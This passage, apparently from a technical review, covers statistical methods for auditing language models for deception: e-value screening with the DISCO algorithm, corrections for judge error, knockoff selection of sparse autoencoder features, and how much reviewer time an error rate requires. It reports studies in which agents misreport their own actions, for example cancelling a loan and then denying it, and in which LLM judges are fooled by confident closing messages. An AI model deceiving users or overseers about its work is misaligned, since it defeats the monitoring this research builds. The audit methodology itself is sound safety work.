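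The researchers had no list of the models' true behaviours, so they used replication in place of ground truth. A fresh agent, told to try to disprove the hypothesis, ran 100 new prompts. The researchers counted a discovery as true if the new p-value was at most 0.05. Their main measure of the false discovery rate was Storey's estimator, applied to the new p-values. This test can miss a weak but real pattern, and it can also confirm a false one if the checking agent makes the same mistake as the investigator, which is possible because both ran on the same AI model.

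### DISCO

e-BH requires the auditor to fix K, the number of hypotheses, in advance. An investigator with 900 prompts to spend in batches of 30 could test up to 30 hypotheses, so a safe K is 30, and at a 10% target a lone discovery needs an e-value of 300. If the investigator ends up testing only ten, a K of 10 would have required just 100.

The proof fails if K is the number of hypotheses actually proposed instead of a number fixed in advance. Suppose an investigator stops proposing hypotheses as soon as one looks strong. When a false hypothesis gets a high e-value by chance, the list stays short, so the limit is low. The average of e/K can then be larger than the average of e divided by a fixed K.

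Madras and colleagues' algorithm, DISCO (Discovery through Iterative Search with COarsened e-processes), avoids this by restricting what the investigator can see and do. In each round it either proposes a new hypothesis or returns to an old one. It commits to a statistical test the first time it examines a hypothesis. A separate model call writes the prompts, the target model answers them, and DISCO multiplies the hypothesis's running e-value by the new one. Two restrictions make the final count usable:

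- **Freezing.** The investigator can't return to a hypothesis once its e-value reaches a ceiling, 50 in the main experiments, or once it has had three rounds. It also abandoned hypotheses whose e-value fell below 0.99.
- **Binning.** When it chooses what to test next, the investigator sees only whether each e-value is low, medium or above the ceiling. It never sees the exact value or the target model's replies.

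Once we know a false hypothesis's history of bins, its exact e-value tells us nothing more about how many hypotheses the investigator went on to test. This makes it possible to separate e from K in the proof. The resulting guarantee is

false discovery rate ≤ qA + K_max × H

where K_max is the largest possible number of hypotheses, H is the chance that a false hypothesis ever reaches the ceiling, and A is the largest average e-value, after any permitted number of rounds, of a false hypothesis that stays below it. Simulation gives both A and H. With κ = ½, a ceiling of 200, three rounds, at most 30 hypotheses and a 5% target, A is 1.00 and H is 0.00006, so the bound is 5.2%. With κ = 0.2 and a ceiling of 50, it rises to about 12%, and DISCO has to run e-BH with a stricter target to compensate. The experiments used a version that computes the bound from what happened in the particular run,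 and which holds with a probability of about 97%.

The proof also assumes that the distribution of p-values under the null is known and that each reply depends only on its own prompt. An agent that remembers earlier conversations would violate the second assumption.

The table shows the average number of discoveries that replicated and the estimated false discovery rate. The target is 10% for every method that has one.

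| Method | Text tasks | Image tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 1.0 (93%) | 3.6 (67%) |
| Investigator agent | 4.0 (27%) | 3.5 (53%) |
| Investigator agent with e-BH | 3.0 (2%) | 2.4 (10%) |
| Round-by-round search, K fixed in advance | 4.4 (1%) | 4.1 (0%) |
| DISCO | 7.1 (0%) | 6.9 (1%) |
| Accept any hypothesis whose e-value reaches 10 | 7.9 (1%) | 5.9 (1%) |

DISCO found over 60% more true patterns than the same kind of search with a fixed K. Hiding the replies did no obvious harm. Half of DISCO's runs used a variant that shows the investigator everything but has a weaker bound. On the text tasks, this variant found an average of 5.3 true patterns, while the restricted one found 8.9. But on the mirroring task, DISCO found only about one pattern per run, no better than the fixed-K search.

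The method in the last row does surprisingly well even though it doesn't guarantee a limit on the false discovery rate. It only limits the chance of accepting each false hypothesis to 10%, which is enough when many of the proposed patterns are real. In a simulation where real patterns were rare, it accepted too many false ones, while DISCO stayed within its target. Screening for deception is probably closer to this simulation, since an investigator may have to try many situations before finding one in which a model deceives.

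### The judge's errors

In the text tasks, a program counted the words or searched for hedging phrases, so there was little doubt about what each reply contained. Whether a reply is deceptive usually takes a judge, and the null then has to include the judge's error rate, as noted earlier. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give the conversion for judges of harmful or incorrect outputs. If the null allows a true rate of a, the rate of flags it allows is

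f + (r − f) × a

where f is the judge's false positive rate and r its recall. For a judge with a 5% false positive rate and 80% recall, a null of 5% deception becomes a null of 8.75% flags. Six flags in 30 replies then have a p-value of 0.043 instead of 0.0033, and the e-value drops from 8.7 to 2.4. Three such batches give about 14, far below the 200 needed.

Ignoring the judge's errors does more damage with e-values than with a single test, because the error compounds across batches. Wang and Ramdas show that if null e-values average 1 + ε instead of 1, the bound on the false discovery rate grows by the same factor. With this judge and an uncorrected null of 5%, the e-value of a model that deceives in exactly 5% of replies would average about 2 after one batch and about 8 after three, so a nominal 10% target would guarantee almost nothing.

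The auditor has to estimate f and r from replies that people have labelled, and Feng and colleagues widen their threshold to allow for the uncertainty in these estimates. When deception is rare, most of that uncertainty comes from f. If f is estimated at 5% from 100 honest labelled replies, its true value could plausibly be almost 9%, which would raise the flag rate under the null to about 12%. Judging more replies doesn't reduce this uncertainty.

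A weak judge can make the test impractical. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested five language models as judges of whether customer-service agents had done what they claimed. No combination of judge and prompt had an AUROC above 0.65, because the judges tended to believe confident closing messages. Suppose a judge flags 45% of false claims and 30% of true ones. If the rate of false claims rose from 5% to 20%, the rate of flags would rise only from 30.8% to 33%, and detecting that change would take thousands of replies. Checking claims against the database, as Advani did to establish which were false, avoids this problem.

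The judge's error rate may also differ between patterns. Sethi and colleagues' benchmark included 336 queries for information the tool was never meant to provide. When the model truthfully said so, the judge often called it an invented excuse. A human annotator checked ten of these labels and rejected them all. An AI investigator could have wrongly concluded that the model makes up excuses in this situation, and the finding would have replicated with the same judge. The auditor therefore needs labelled replies to the kind of prompt the hypothesis is about.

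### Patterns that depend on how the prompts were written

e-BH tolerates any dependence between hypotheses, but each e-value has to be valid on its own, and the binomial test behind it assumes that the 30 replies are independent. Suppose they come from five templates, six replies each, and the model either always or never deceives on a given template. If it deceives on 5% of templates, the chance of six or more deceptive replies is 23%, and the supposed p-value of 0.0033 is about 70 times too small. The prompts need to be separate draws from the situation that the hypothesis describes.

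Even a valid test's result applies only to prompts generated the way the investigator generated them. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern may not hold for other prompts and leave the question to future work. Rates of deception can vary widely between settings. In Sethi and colleagues' setting, an investigator that simulated tool failures as timeouts would have found no dishonesty, while one that used redacted values would have found it in almost half the replies. The overall rate also depended on the system prompt. It was 10% with no instruction about tool output and about 25% with the standard prompt of CrewAI, a popular agent framework, though they tested the CrewAI prompt with a slightly different procedure. The rate fell below 1% when they added an instruction to state whether the retrieval had succeeded before answering. In Advani's data, false claims of success made up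 45% to 48% of failures in airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom support.

An auditor who wants to claim that a pattern holds across several ways of writing prompts should test each way separately and use the smallest e-value. This is valid because if the pattern fails for any one way, the e-value for that way averages at most 1, and the smallest e-value can't be larger. Multiplying the e-values would only test whether the pattern holds for at least one way. If 13 of 30 replies were deceptive with redacted values and none were with timeouts, the e-values would be nearly 20,000 and 0.5. Their product, almost 10,000, is strong evidence that the model deceives after at least one of these kinds of tool failure, but the 0.5 doesn't support the claim that it deceives after both.

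## Selecting neurons and features with knockoffs

An auditor who knows when a model deceives may next look for the internal features associated with deception. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers tens of thousands of candidates, many of which will seem related to lying when they are not. Knockoffs are a statistical method for this kind of search, best known for their use in genetics. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied them to SAE features to study sentiment in film reviews rather than deception. Researchers who look for deception features have used simpler methods.

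### Chance and correlated neighbours

Suppose an auditor has 500 lies, 500 honest answers and an SAE with 32,000 features. Even if none of the features were related to lying, about 320 would have a p-value of 0.01 or less. To limit these false positives, the auditor can shuffle the labels to get a p-value for each feature, then run Benjamini-Hochberg on all 32,000. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) applies the same two steps to voxels, the small blocks that make up a brain scan.

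With so many features, the auditor needs many shuffles. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) used 10,000 to test whether models could predict people's emotional ratings of words from SAE features. That is plenty for a few models, but 10,000 shuffles can't give a p-value below about 0.0001. With 32,000 features and a 10% target, Benjamini-Hochberg would select no features unless at least 32 reached that minimum. Selecting a single feature on its own would require about 320,000 shuffles.

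More shuffles don't help with correlated neighbours. Suppose one feature does distinguish lies, and its average activation is half a standard deviation higher in lies than in honest answers. A second feature has a correlation of 0.6 with the first and no other connection to lying. Its average will be 0.3 standard deviations higher in lies. With 500 examples of each, that difference gives a typical p-value of about two in a million, so Benjamini-Hochberg will select the second feature. This counts as a correct selection, because the test is for any association with lying. But it misleads an auditor who wants to know which features matter, and a feature can have many such neighbours.

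### A different null hypothesis

Shuffling the labels tests the marginal null that a feature, considered on its own, has no association with the label. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) uses the conditional null that a feature adds no information about the label once all the other features are known. The second feature in the example satisfies the conditional null because it is linked to lying only through the first.

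Conditional tests can also find features that marginal tests miss. In an example from Candès and colleagues, a label is 1 if exactly one of two fair coins lands heads, and neither coin alone is associated with the label. Lying could have the same structure, since a model lies if it affirms a statement it believes false or denies one it believes true. If one feature represents "I believe this" and another "I am affirming this", and all four combinations are equally common, each feature is equally active in lies and honest answers.

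A weakness of the conditional null is that it counts duplicate features as uninformative. If two features always carry the same information about lying, neither adds anything once the other is known, so both are null. SAEs often split one concept across several similar features, so an auditor could miss all of them.

Ordinary regression p-values are unreliable with many features, even though the regression seems to test each feature conditional on the others. When Candès and colleagues simulated logistic regressions with 500 examples and 200 features, a null feature got a p-value of 0.001 or less in 1.5% to 2.3% of runs, around 20 times too often. They also describe a valid test that replaces one feature at a time with random draws from its distribution given the other features. This test requires refitting the model many times for every feature, whereas knockoffs need only one fit.

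### How to make a knockoff

A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a feature that keeps its correlations with the other features but carries no further information about the label. Formally, the auditor must generate the knockoffs without looking at the labels, and swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all features and knockoffs unchanged.

In the example, the second feature's knockoff also has a correlation of 0.6 with the first feature. The knockoff is therefore as good a stand-in for the first feature as the second feature is, so the second feature can score higher than its knockoff only by luck. The first feature should score higher than its own knockoff, because it has a direct link to lying that the knockoff lacks.

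If the features follow a joint normal distribution, there is a simple recipe. Let Σ be their covariance matrix, x one example's activations (measured from their averages) and S a diagonal matrix that the auditor chooses. The knockoffs for that example are a random draw from a normal distribution with

mean x − xΣ⁻¹S and covariance 2S − SΣ⁻¹S

Knockoffs made this way have the same covariances with one another as the original features do. A feature also has the same covariance with another feature's knockoff as with the other feature itself. Only the covariance between a feature and its own knockoff differs, and it equals the feature's variance minus s, the feature's entry in S.

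A larger s makes a feature easier to tell from its knockoff, which raises recall, but correlations between features limit how large s can be. In the simplest version, every feature has the same s, which can't exceed twice the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. If all variances are 1 and just two features have a correlation of 0.95, s can be at most 0.1 for every feature, so each one has a correlation of at least 0.9 with its own knockoff. Candès and colleagues warn that this version has very low power when there are many features, and they give other versions that let s differ between features.

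### From knockoffs to a list of features

The auditor then fits one model that predicts the label from the features and their knockoffs together. A common choice is logistic regression with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. For each feature,

W = |coefficient of the feature| − |coefficient of its knockoff|

A large positive W is evidence that the feature matters. For a target false discovery rate q, the "knockoff+" rule finds the smallest threshold t > 0 at which

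(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and selects every feature with W ≥ t.

The rule works because W is equally likely to be positive or negative for every null feature. Swapping a null feature with its knockoff reverses the sign of W without changing the joint distribution of the features, knockoffs and labels. The same argument applies to any set of null features at once, so their signs are independent even if the features are strongly correlated. The number of null features with W ≤ −t is therefore a good estimate of the number of false discoveries, which are the null features with W ≥ t.

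To turn this into a guarantee, let V₊ be the number of null features with W ≥ t, V₋ the number with W ≤ −t, and R the number of features selected. Then

false discovery proportion = V₊/R = [V₊/(1 + V₋)] × [(1 + V₋)/R]

The rule keeps the last factor at or below q. For n fair coins, the average of heads/(1 + tails) is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so the other factor averages less than 1 at any fixed threshold. Barber and Candès proved in 2015 that this factor's average is still at most 1 when the rule sets the threshold from the data. So the false discovery rate is at most q, however the features relate to the label.

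### Ten features or none

Because of the "1 +" in the rule, at a 10% target the method selects either at least ten features or none. Even with no negative values beyond the threshold, 1/R is at most 0.1 only if R is at least 10. With one negative value beyond the threshold, the method has to select at least 20 features, and with two, at least 30.

Suppose that exactly six features matter for deception and that they have the six largest values of |W|, all positive. The method can return them only if it also selects four null features, which essentially requires the next four signs, each a coin flip, to be positive. The probability is about 1 in 16. Otherwise, the auditor gets an empty list, even if the evidence for all six features is overwhelming.

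An auditor who expects only a few deception features could raise the target to 20%, which lowers the minimum list size to five. Candès and colleagues give a version without the "1 +", which can return a single feature. That version controls a weaker quantity, the average of V₊/(R + 1/q). At a 10% target, the 1/q term adds ten to the denominator, so a list of six features that are all false counts as 6/16, or 38% false. Marginal tests with Benjamini-Hochberg have no minimum list size, so they may work better for a short list if the auditor then checks each feature for correlated neighbours.

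### A trial on film reviews

Enkhbayar used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and 4,096 film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. He kept the 512 SAE features with the highest average activation, out of 32,768 at one layer, and made Gaussian knockoffs for them. The method selected 129 of these features at a target false discovery rate of 10%. He concluded that about a quarter of the most active features "genuinely encode task-relevant information" and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations.

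The 10% guarantee depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the features, and a normal distribution is a poor model of SAE features because they are never negative and are often exactly zero. One of the ten top-ranked features was active in only 5% of sentences. The Gaussian recipe adds normal noise to such a feature, so its knockoff is almost never exactly zero and is often negative. Swapping the feature with its knockoff would visibly change the data, which violates the swap condition.

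Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018) proved in *Robust inference with knockoffs* that the false discovery rate can exceed its target in proportion to the error in the assumed distribution of each feature given the others. Their bounds cover the worst case, so the actual excess may be much smaller. But they cite simulations in which knockoffs that matched only the means and covariances failed to control the rate for features with heavy tails. The paper on film reviews doesn't measure this error, so it doesn't establish that its false discovery rate stayed within the 10% target.

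Estimating the features' distribution takes no labels, so an auditor can make better knockoffs by running the model on millions of unlabelled texts and, as Barber and colleagues suggest for data of this kind, training a generative model to produce them. For a quick check, the auditor can shuffle the labels, which makes every feature null. If W is then positive much more or less often than negative, the knockoffs are faulty.

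Keeping only the most active features doesn't bias the test, since the choice doesn't depend on the labels, but it does weaken the conclusion. A selected feature adds information about the labels beyond the other 511, but it may do so only because it is correlated with one of the 32,256 features that Enkhbayar left out. Features that are active only during deception would probably be rarely active, so this filter could discard them. He points out that some of the selected features are rarely active and that this argues against filtering by activation.

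The paper's comparison of selected and unselected features makes the result look stronger than it is. The average W of the selected features is 5.4 times the average |W| of the rest, and the paper describes ratios of 2 to 3 as the usual standard for a meaningful signal. The selected features are by definition the ones with the largest W, so the top quarter would have a ratio of about 2 even if all 512 values were normally distributed noise.

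The other figure, the classifier's accuracy of 77.4%, was measured on the same sentences that trained it. According to the text, the classifier used all 512 features and their knockoffs. A least-squares classifier with that many random inputs would get about 72% of 4,096 random labels right. According to a caption, the classifier used only the 129 selected features, and with that many random inputs it would get 57% right.

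Enkhbayar also interprets the features with the most negative W, down to −0.445, as misleading ones whose knockoffs provide "more useful signal". But a negative W doesn't show that a feature is misleading. Null features produce negative values half the time, and the method relies on those values to estimate the number of false discoveries.

Some of the 383 unselected features are also informative. Of the 512 values of W, 332 were positive and 180 were not. If the knockoffs were valid, about 360 null features would be enough to produce the 180 values that were not positive, which leaves at least 150 or so informative features. The list of 129 probably contains fewer than 120 of them, so the method missed dozens of informative features. Other unselected features may carry plenty of information about sentiment that a neighbouring feature also carries.

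### How deception studies choose features

Studies of deception have mostly chosen features by the size of a difference between conditions or by the features' descriptions. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models whether factual statements were true, instructing them either to be honest or to be deceptive and answer incorrectly. At each layer of a Llama model, they ranked about 128,000 SAE features by the difference in average activation between the two prompts and examined the top two. Some of these were active almost exclusively under one prompt, so they are unlikely to be flukes. But two features would top the ranking even if no difference were real, and the ranking doesn't show how many of the features further down are false discoveries.

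In preliminary work on simulated insider trading, *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) also ranked features by how much they differed between responses in which a model made an illegal trade and responses in which it refused. The top features had descriptions such as "financial trading transactions" and "quantity fields in structured data". These describe the content of a response that makes a trade, whether or not anyone is deceived.

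Choosing features by description is risky because the descriptions may be wrong. Another language model usually writes them from texts that activate the feature. In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues had models play a game in which lying about their secret role helped them win. Features with descriptions such as "deception and betrayal" were mostly inactive while a Gemma model lied.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a detector from 1,598 SAE features whose descriptions contained words like "lie" or "deceit". Its AUROC was 0.903, compared with 0.993 for a detector that used the model's raw activations. They thought the SAE features might help when labels are scarce, but the raw-activation detector was also better with only 300 labelled examples. The keyword search may partly explain the gap, since it would miss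 any useful feature with an unrelated description.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* removes that complication by comparing all 131,072 SAE features of one layer of Gemma 2 27B with the raw activations of the same layer. The table shows AUROCs on four types of lies. The middle columns are for logistic probes trained on a different dataset of lies. For the last two columns, *Beyond Liars' Bench* trained probes on half of each test set, using activations recorded after a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive.

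| Type of lie | Raw, other training data | SAE, other training data | Raw, same type | SAE, same type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Hiding knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

SAE features give no clear gain in either case. The study didn't test the small differences for significance, but the choice of training data clearly matters far more than the choice between SAE features and raw activations. The best reason to use SAE features is that they might reveal what a detector responds to, but this requires the auditor to know what each feature represents.

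### Lying and being told to lie

Controlling the false discovery rate can't correct a label that measures the wrong thing. In their experiment, Long and colleagues used the instruction as the label, so knockoffs would select a feature that merely responds to the word "dishonest" in the prompt, and that feature would count as a true discovery.

The Llama model did not always give false answers when told to deceive. On one set of everyday claims, it still answered 30% correctly, compared with 77% when told to be honest. An auditor could look for features that differ between the false and correct answers given under the deceptive prompt. This comparison should include only claims that the model gets right under a neutral prompt, because a model that is mistaken about a fact can give the correct answer while trying to lie.

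New examples from the same prompts show whether a feature's association with the label was a fluke, which is the error that knockoffs limit. Examples with different wording, or lies that nobody requested, show whether the feature tracks lying more generally. The knockoff guarantee does not cover these examples, because it assumes that all examples are independent draws from one population.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* how much such tests can change the conclusions, though they study reasoning rather than deception. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features with the largest standardised difference in activation between reasoning and other text. They then inserted a few of the words that most activate each feature into ordinary text, which significantly raised the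 activation of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination.

A language model wrote counterexamples for 248 of the remaining features, looking for non-reasoning text that activated the feature and paraphrased reasoning that did not. No feature passed, but the test was strict. The language model had up to ten rounds to find exceptions, and a useful but imperfect feature would fail. Ma and colleagues also argue mathematically that the pressure towards sparse features favours a stable cue, such as the word "wait", over a behaviour that takes many forms. If lying takes many forms, an SAE may have clear features for "secret" or "hidden" and none for lying itself. An auditor could test a supposed deception feature by adding such words to honest answers and rephrasing lies without them.

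Researchers can test whether a feature affects the model's behaviour by steering, which means raising or lowering the feature's activation while the model runs, and checking whether the model still lies. DeLeeuw and colleagues steered more than 100 features related to deception in Llama 3.3 70B, but this never stopped the model from lying about its role in a game. Suppressing a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas. A feature that fails this test may still be useful for detection, since its activation can accompany lying without causing it.

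Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, had more success with steering. Transcoders are similar to SAEs but imitate the computation a layer performs. In each of 100 prompts, the researchers gave Qwen3-4B a secret word, told it to keep the word hidden, and then asked for it. They chose 112 features by hand, starting from words such as "hidden" and keeping the features that changed an answer when steered. Suppressing the ten most common features made the model reveal the word in every case where it had previously withheld it.

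Any answer that withheld the word counted as deceptive, so the features may represent obedience to a request for secrecy. Amplifying the same ten features made the model withhold the word in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it. But it also made the model reveal the word in half of the cases where it had withheld it, which suggests that strong steering partly just disrupts the model.

The controls also limit what the result shows. Lim and colleagues compared the ten features with 100 random groups drawn from the rest of their list and reported p < 0.001. Ranking one result against 100 controls can't give a p-value below 1/101, or about 0.01, so the reported figure must depend on a further assumption. Because every control came from the same list of supposed deception features, the comparison doesn't show what steering unrelated features would do. Better controls would be features outside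 the list that are about as active as the ten and are steered equally strongly. An auditor who steers hundreds of features one at a time also needs to correct for the number of interventions, just as they would for the number of features in the original search.

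## How much human review an error rate requires

The target for the false discovery rate also determines how many hours people will spend reading transcripts. The workload calculation applies to any screen, but most evidence on how well reviewers and judges perform comes from studies of benchmark flaws, rule-breaking and overeager agents, not deception.

### From a false share to hours

If people review every lead,

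reviews = true leads / (1 − false share)

hours = reviews × minutes per review / 60

Finding 100 true leads therefore takes 111 reviews when 10% of leads are false, 200 when half are, and 1,000 when 90% are. The table applies this to the invented screen, assuming 30 minutes per review.

| Rule | Reviews | Hours | True leads | Reviews per extra true lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% | 37 | 19 | 34 | 1.1 |
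| Benjamini-Hochberg at 50% | 181 | 90 | 90 | 2.5 |
| p ≤ 0.01, no correction | 1,148 | 574 | 150 | 16 |

The last column compares each row with the one above it. Loosening the target from 10% to 50% requires about 2.5 more reviews for each additional true lead. Dropping the correction takes about 16 more reviews per additional true lead, or eight hours of reading.

These figures are averages over each step, and the last leads on a list take more reviews per true lead. If a lead has a local fdr of ℓ (the probability that it is honest), finding one more true lead at that score takes 1/(1 − ℓ) reviews. That is 1.3 reviews at the cut-off of 3.96, about five at 3.12 and more than 40 at 2.33.

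### Starting from the hours available

Many auditors have a fixed number of reviewer hours and need to choose a threshold that fits them. With 40 hours, an auditor can review the 80 highest-scoring transcripts. In the invented screen, the threshold would fall near 3.53, and about 21 of the 80 leads, or 26%, would be false.

The auditor can estimate that share without knowing the base rate by multiplying the p-value of the 81st transcript, the first one left out, by the batch size and dividing by 80. Here that gives 0.00021 × 100,000 / 80, or 26%. If the p-values are independent, the estimate is on average at least as high as the actual share. An honest transcript gets into the top 80 only if its p-value is below the 80th smallest of the others. The chance of that is at most that 80th smallest value, which can't exceed the 81st smallest in the whole batch. Adding up these chances over all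 the honest transcripts gives the result.

The argument requires the auditor to choose the number 80 before seeing the scores. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee likewise requires a target chosen in advance. Suppose a batch contains no deception, and an auditor tries targets of 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn, stopping at the first that returns any leads. If the p-values are independent, there is a 50% chance that one of these targets returns leads, all of them false. The practice therefore has a false discovery rate of 50%, even when the auditor stops at 5% and reports that figure.

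An auditor who wants a guarantee and a manageable workload can fix a target and a maximum list length beforehand. Benjamini-Hochberg then considers only lists of up to, say, 80 transcripts and takes the longest one whose last p-value is within the limit for a list of that length. The usual proof still works, because lowering the p-value of a flagged transcript doesn't change the length of the list. In the invented screen, this flags about 37 transcripts at a 10% target and all 80 at a 50% target. Cutting off an ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg list after 80 transcripts is a different procedure, because the 80th p-value may be above the limit for a list of 80.

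An auditor can also choose the target using one batch and apply it to the next. With e-values, the auditor can choose the target after seeing the results, because the inequality behind e-BH holds for every target at once. The false discovery proportion divided by the chosen target still averages at most 1. But even with e-values calculated from the true score distributions, e-BH at 10% would usually return nothing in the invented screen.

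### When to stop reading

The best place to stop depends on what a missed deception costs. Let c be the cost of a review and L the cost of missing a deceptive transcript. Reviewing a transcript with a local fdr of ℓ costs c and prevents a loss of L with probability 1 − ℓ. The review is worthwhile if (1 − ℓ)L is at least c, which means

ℓ ≤ 1 − c/L

The table applies this rule to the invented screen.

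| Cost of a miss | Highest local fdr worth reviewing | Score cut-off | Reviews | True leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 reviews | 50% | 3.57 | 75 | 57 |
| 10 reviews | 90% | 2.84 | 340 | 113 |
| 100 reviews | 99% | 2.04 | 2,200 | 166 |

A threshold also implies how much reviewer time it is worth spending to catch one deceptive output. Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% stops at a local fdr of 24%, which is appropriate only if catching a deceptive output is worth about 1.3 reviews, or 40 minutes of a reviewer's time. Most auditors would presumably say it is worth more. A strict target gives a list with a smaller share of false positives, but an auditor with hours to spare should keep reviewing outputs past the end of that list.

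The rule assumes that the local fdr is accurate and that reviewers never overlook deception. If they catch only 90% of it, the rule should use 0.9L in place of L. If the local fdr is too unstable to use, the auditor can read outputs in order of score and stop when the share of recent reviews that found deception falls below c/L. If L is ten times c, the auditor stops when reviewers have found deception in fewer than five of the last 50 outputs. Chance alone typically moves such a count by about two, so the stopping point will be rough.

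*Bayesian Online Multiple Testing* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a stream of tests in which each decision is final before the next result arrives. It sets an allowance for error, not for reviewer time. If the limit on the average local fdr is 10%, accepting a lead with a local fdr of 1% adds nine percentage points to the allowance, and accepting one at 24% uses fourteen. The paper finds that many standard policies claim too many discoveries when the allowance is low, and that a policy that keeps a small reserve comes much closer to the best result possible in hindsight.

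### A budget for more precise p-values

Perets and Mannor (2026), in *Finite Resources False Discovery Rate Control in Structured Hypothesis Spaces*, also work with a limited budget, but theirs limits the number of draws from the null distribution. For an SAE feature, a draw could be one shuffle of the labels. Each hypothesis gets m draws, and the method counts how many are at least as extreme as the real result.

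With six draws, an ordinary p-value can't go below 1/7. Perets and Mannor avoid this limit by calculating a local false discovery rate (fdr) directly from the count. Under the null, every count from 0 to m is equally likely, while a real effect makes low counts more likely. Their method can also use information from similar hypotheses. They give two decision rules and prove that the first keeps the false discovery rate within its target. The second makes more discoveries when the model is right but may exceed the target slightly.

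The method takes more draws where they could change a decision. A hypothesis is "decided" if the confidence interval for its local fdr lies entirely on one side of the threshold. If the interval includes the threshold, the hypothesis is "ambiguous" and gets more draws, unless no number of draws could settle it.

One test used 805 prompts on which a language model had compared 12 other models with a baseline. Results for six of the models served as evidence on whether a prompt distinguishes good models from bad ones, and results for the other six determined the correct answer. The two rules selected 167 and 168 prompts, about 4% of them wrongly. Benjamini-Hochberg with rough p-values selected 48, about 2% of them wrongly. In simulations of the allocation method, the false discovery rate exceeded its 15% target while the budget was small.

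An auditor could use this approach to save computation when testing thousands of features. It doesn't reduce the number of transcripts people have to read, because a more precise p-value doesn't show whether a transcript is deceptive.

### Reviewers make mistakes too

The hours calculated above buy correct answers only if reviewers are always right. Suppose they confirm 90% of the deceptive leads (their sensitivity) and clear 95% of the honest ones (their specificity). If F is the false share before review, the false share of confirmed cases is

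F(1 − specificity) / [F(1 − specificity) + (1 − F) × sensitivity]

| Leads reviewed | Deceptive, confirmed | Honest, confirmed | False share of confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 30 | 0.2 | 0.6% |
| 181 | 81 | 5 | 5% |
| 1,148 | 135 | 50 | 27% |

More than a quarter of the cases that reviewers confirm after the loose screen are false, compared with almost none after the strict screen, because the same reviewers have 998 honest transcripts to misjudge instead of about four. Having a second reviewer check the 185 cases confirmed after the loose screen would take another 92 hours. This would reduce the false share to 2% if the second reviewer's mistakes were independent of the first's.

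An auditor can measure reviewers' specificity by mixing known honest transcripts in with the leads. If reviewers wrongly confirm five out of 100 honest transcripts, their true error rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. Between about 13% and 45% of the cases they confirm after the loose screen would then be false.

Reviewers' errors aren't independent if they misunderstand the definition in the same way. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, had a judge flag coding agents that edited files when the user had only asked a question. A human checker disagreed with the judge on three of ten cases. In all three, the agent had edited only comments or documentation, which the checker didn't think counted. The written definition covered any edit, so Lim and Neo sided with the judge. A second checker with the same idea of what counted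 would have made the same mistake.

Reviewers also need tool logs, which record the actions an agent executed. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) ran four open models as customer service agents in a simulated bank and scored them on their executed actions. In 26% of the 287 runs that broke a rule, two judges agreed that the agent had told the customer it had not taken the action. In a typical case, the agent cancelled a loan after the withdrawal period had ended, then told the customer that it couldn't cancel it. A reviewer who read only the conversation would record a correct refusal. Huyut treats the 26% as approximate because a scripted customer message presupposed a refusal, which may have encouraged these denials. An auditor should count the time needed to read tool logs in the minutes per review.

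### Sampling what the screen did not flag

After the 10% screen, about 166 deceptive transcripts remain among the 99,963 that it did not flag, or about one in 600. A random sample of 1,000 of these would contain 1.7 deceptive transcripts on average, and about 19% of such samples would contain none. If reviewers find no deceptive transcripts in a random sample of n, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of deception is about 3/n. For a sample of 1,000, the limit is 0.3%, so there could still be about 300 deceptive transcripts among those not flagged. Reviewing the sample would take 500 hours, compared with 19 for the leads.

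The number rises further when reviewers miss some cases. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) calculated that ruling out a flaw rate of 5% takes about 75 clean transcripts with human reviewers who catch 80% of flaws, and about 120 with an automated scanner that catches half. By the same formula, ruling out a deception rate of 0.2% with reviewers who catch 90% of cases would take nearly 1,700.

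If reviewers' specificity is imperfect, the sample would not look clean. At 95% specificity, they would wrongly label about 50 of the 1,000 transcripts as deceptive and correctly label one or two. Taken at face value, these results would mean that the screen had missed more than 5,000 deceptive transcripts. Each apparent miss therefore needs a second check, preferably against evidence that the first reviewer didn't have.

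Sampling heavily just below the threshold is more efficient. In the invented screen, 1,111 transcripts score between 2.33 and 3.96, and 116 of them are deceptive. Reviewing a random 200 of these would take 100 hours and find about 21 deceptive ones. Scaling that count up to all 1,111 would give an estimate of about 116, give or take about 20.

The other 50 misses are among 98,852 low-scoring transcripts, where only one in 2,000 is deceptive. The auditor should sample some of these too, weighting each by the number it represents, because a real detector may give most unprompted deception a low score, as one of Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes did. Sampling only near the threshold could then miss most of the deception. The estimate for the low-scoring group would still be very rough, since a single deceptive transcript in a sample of 1,000 would count as 99.

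### How researchers have checked their judges

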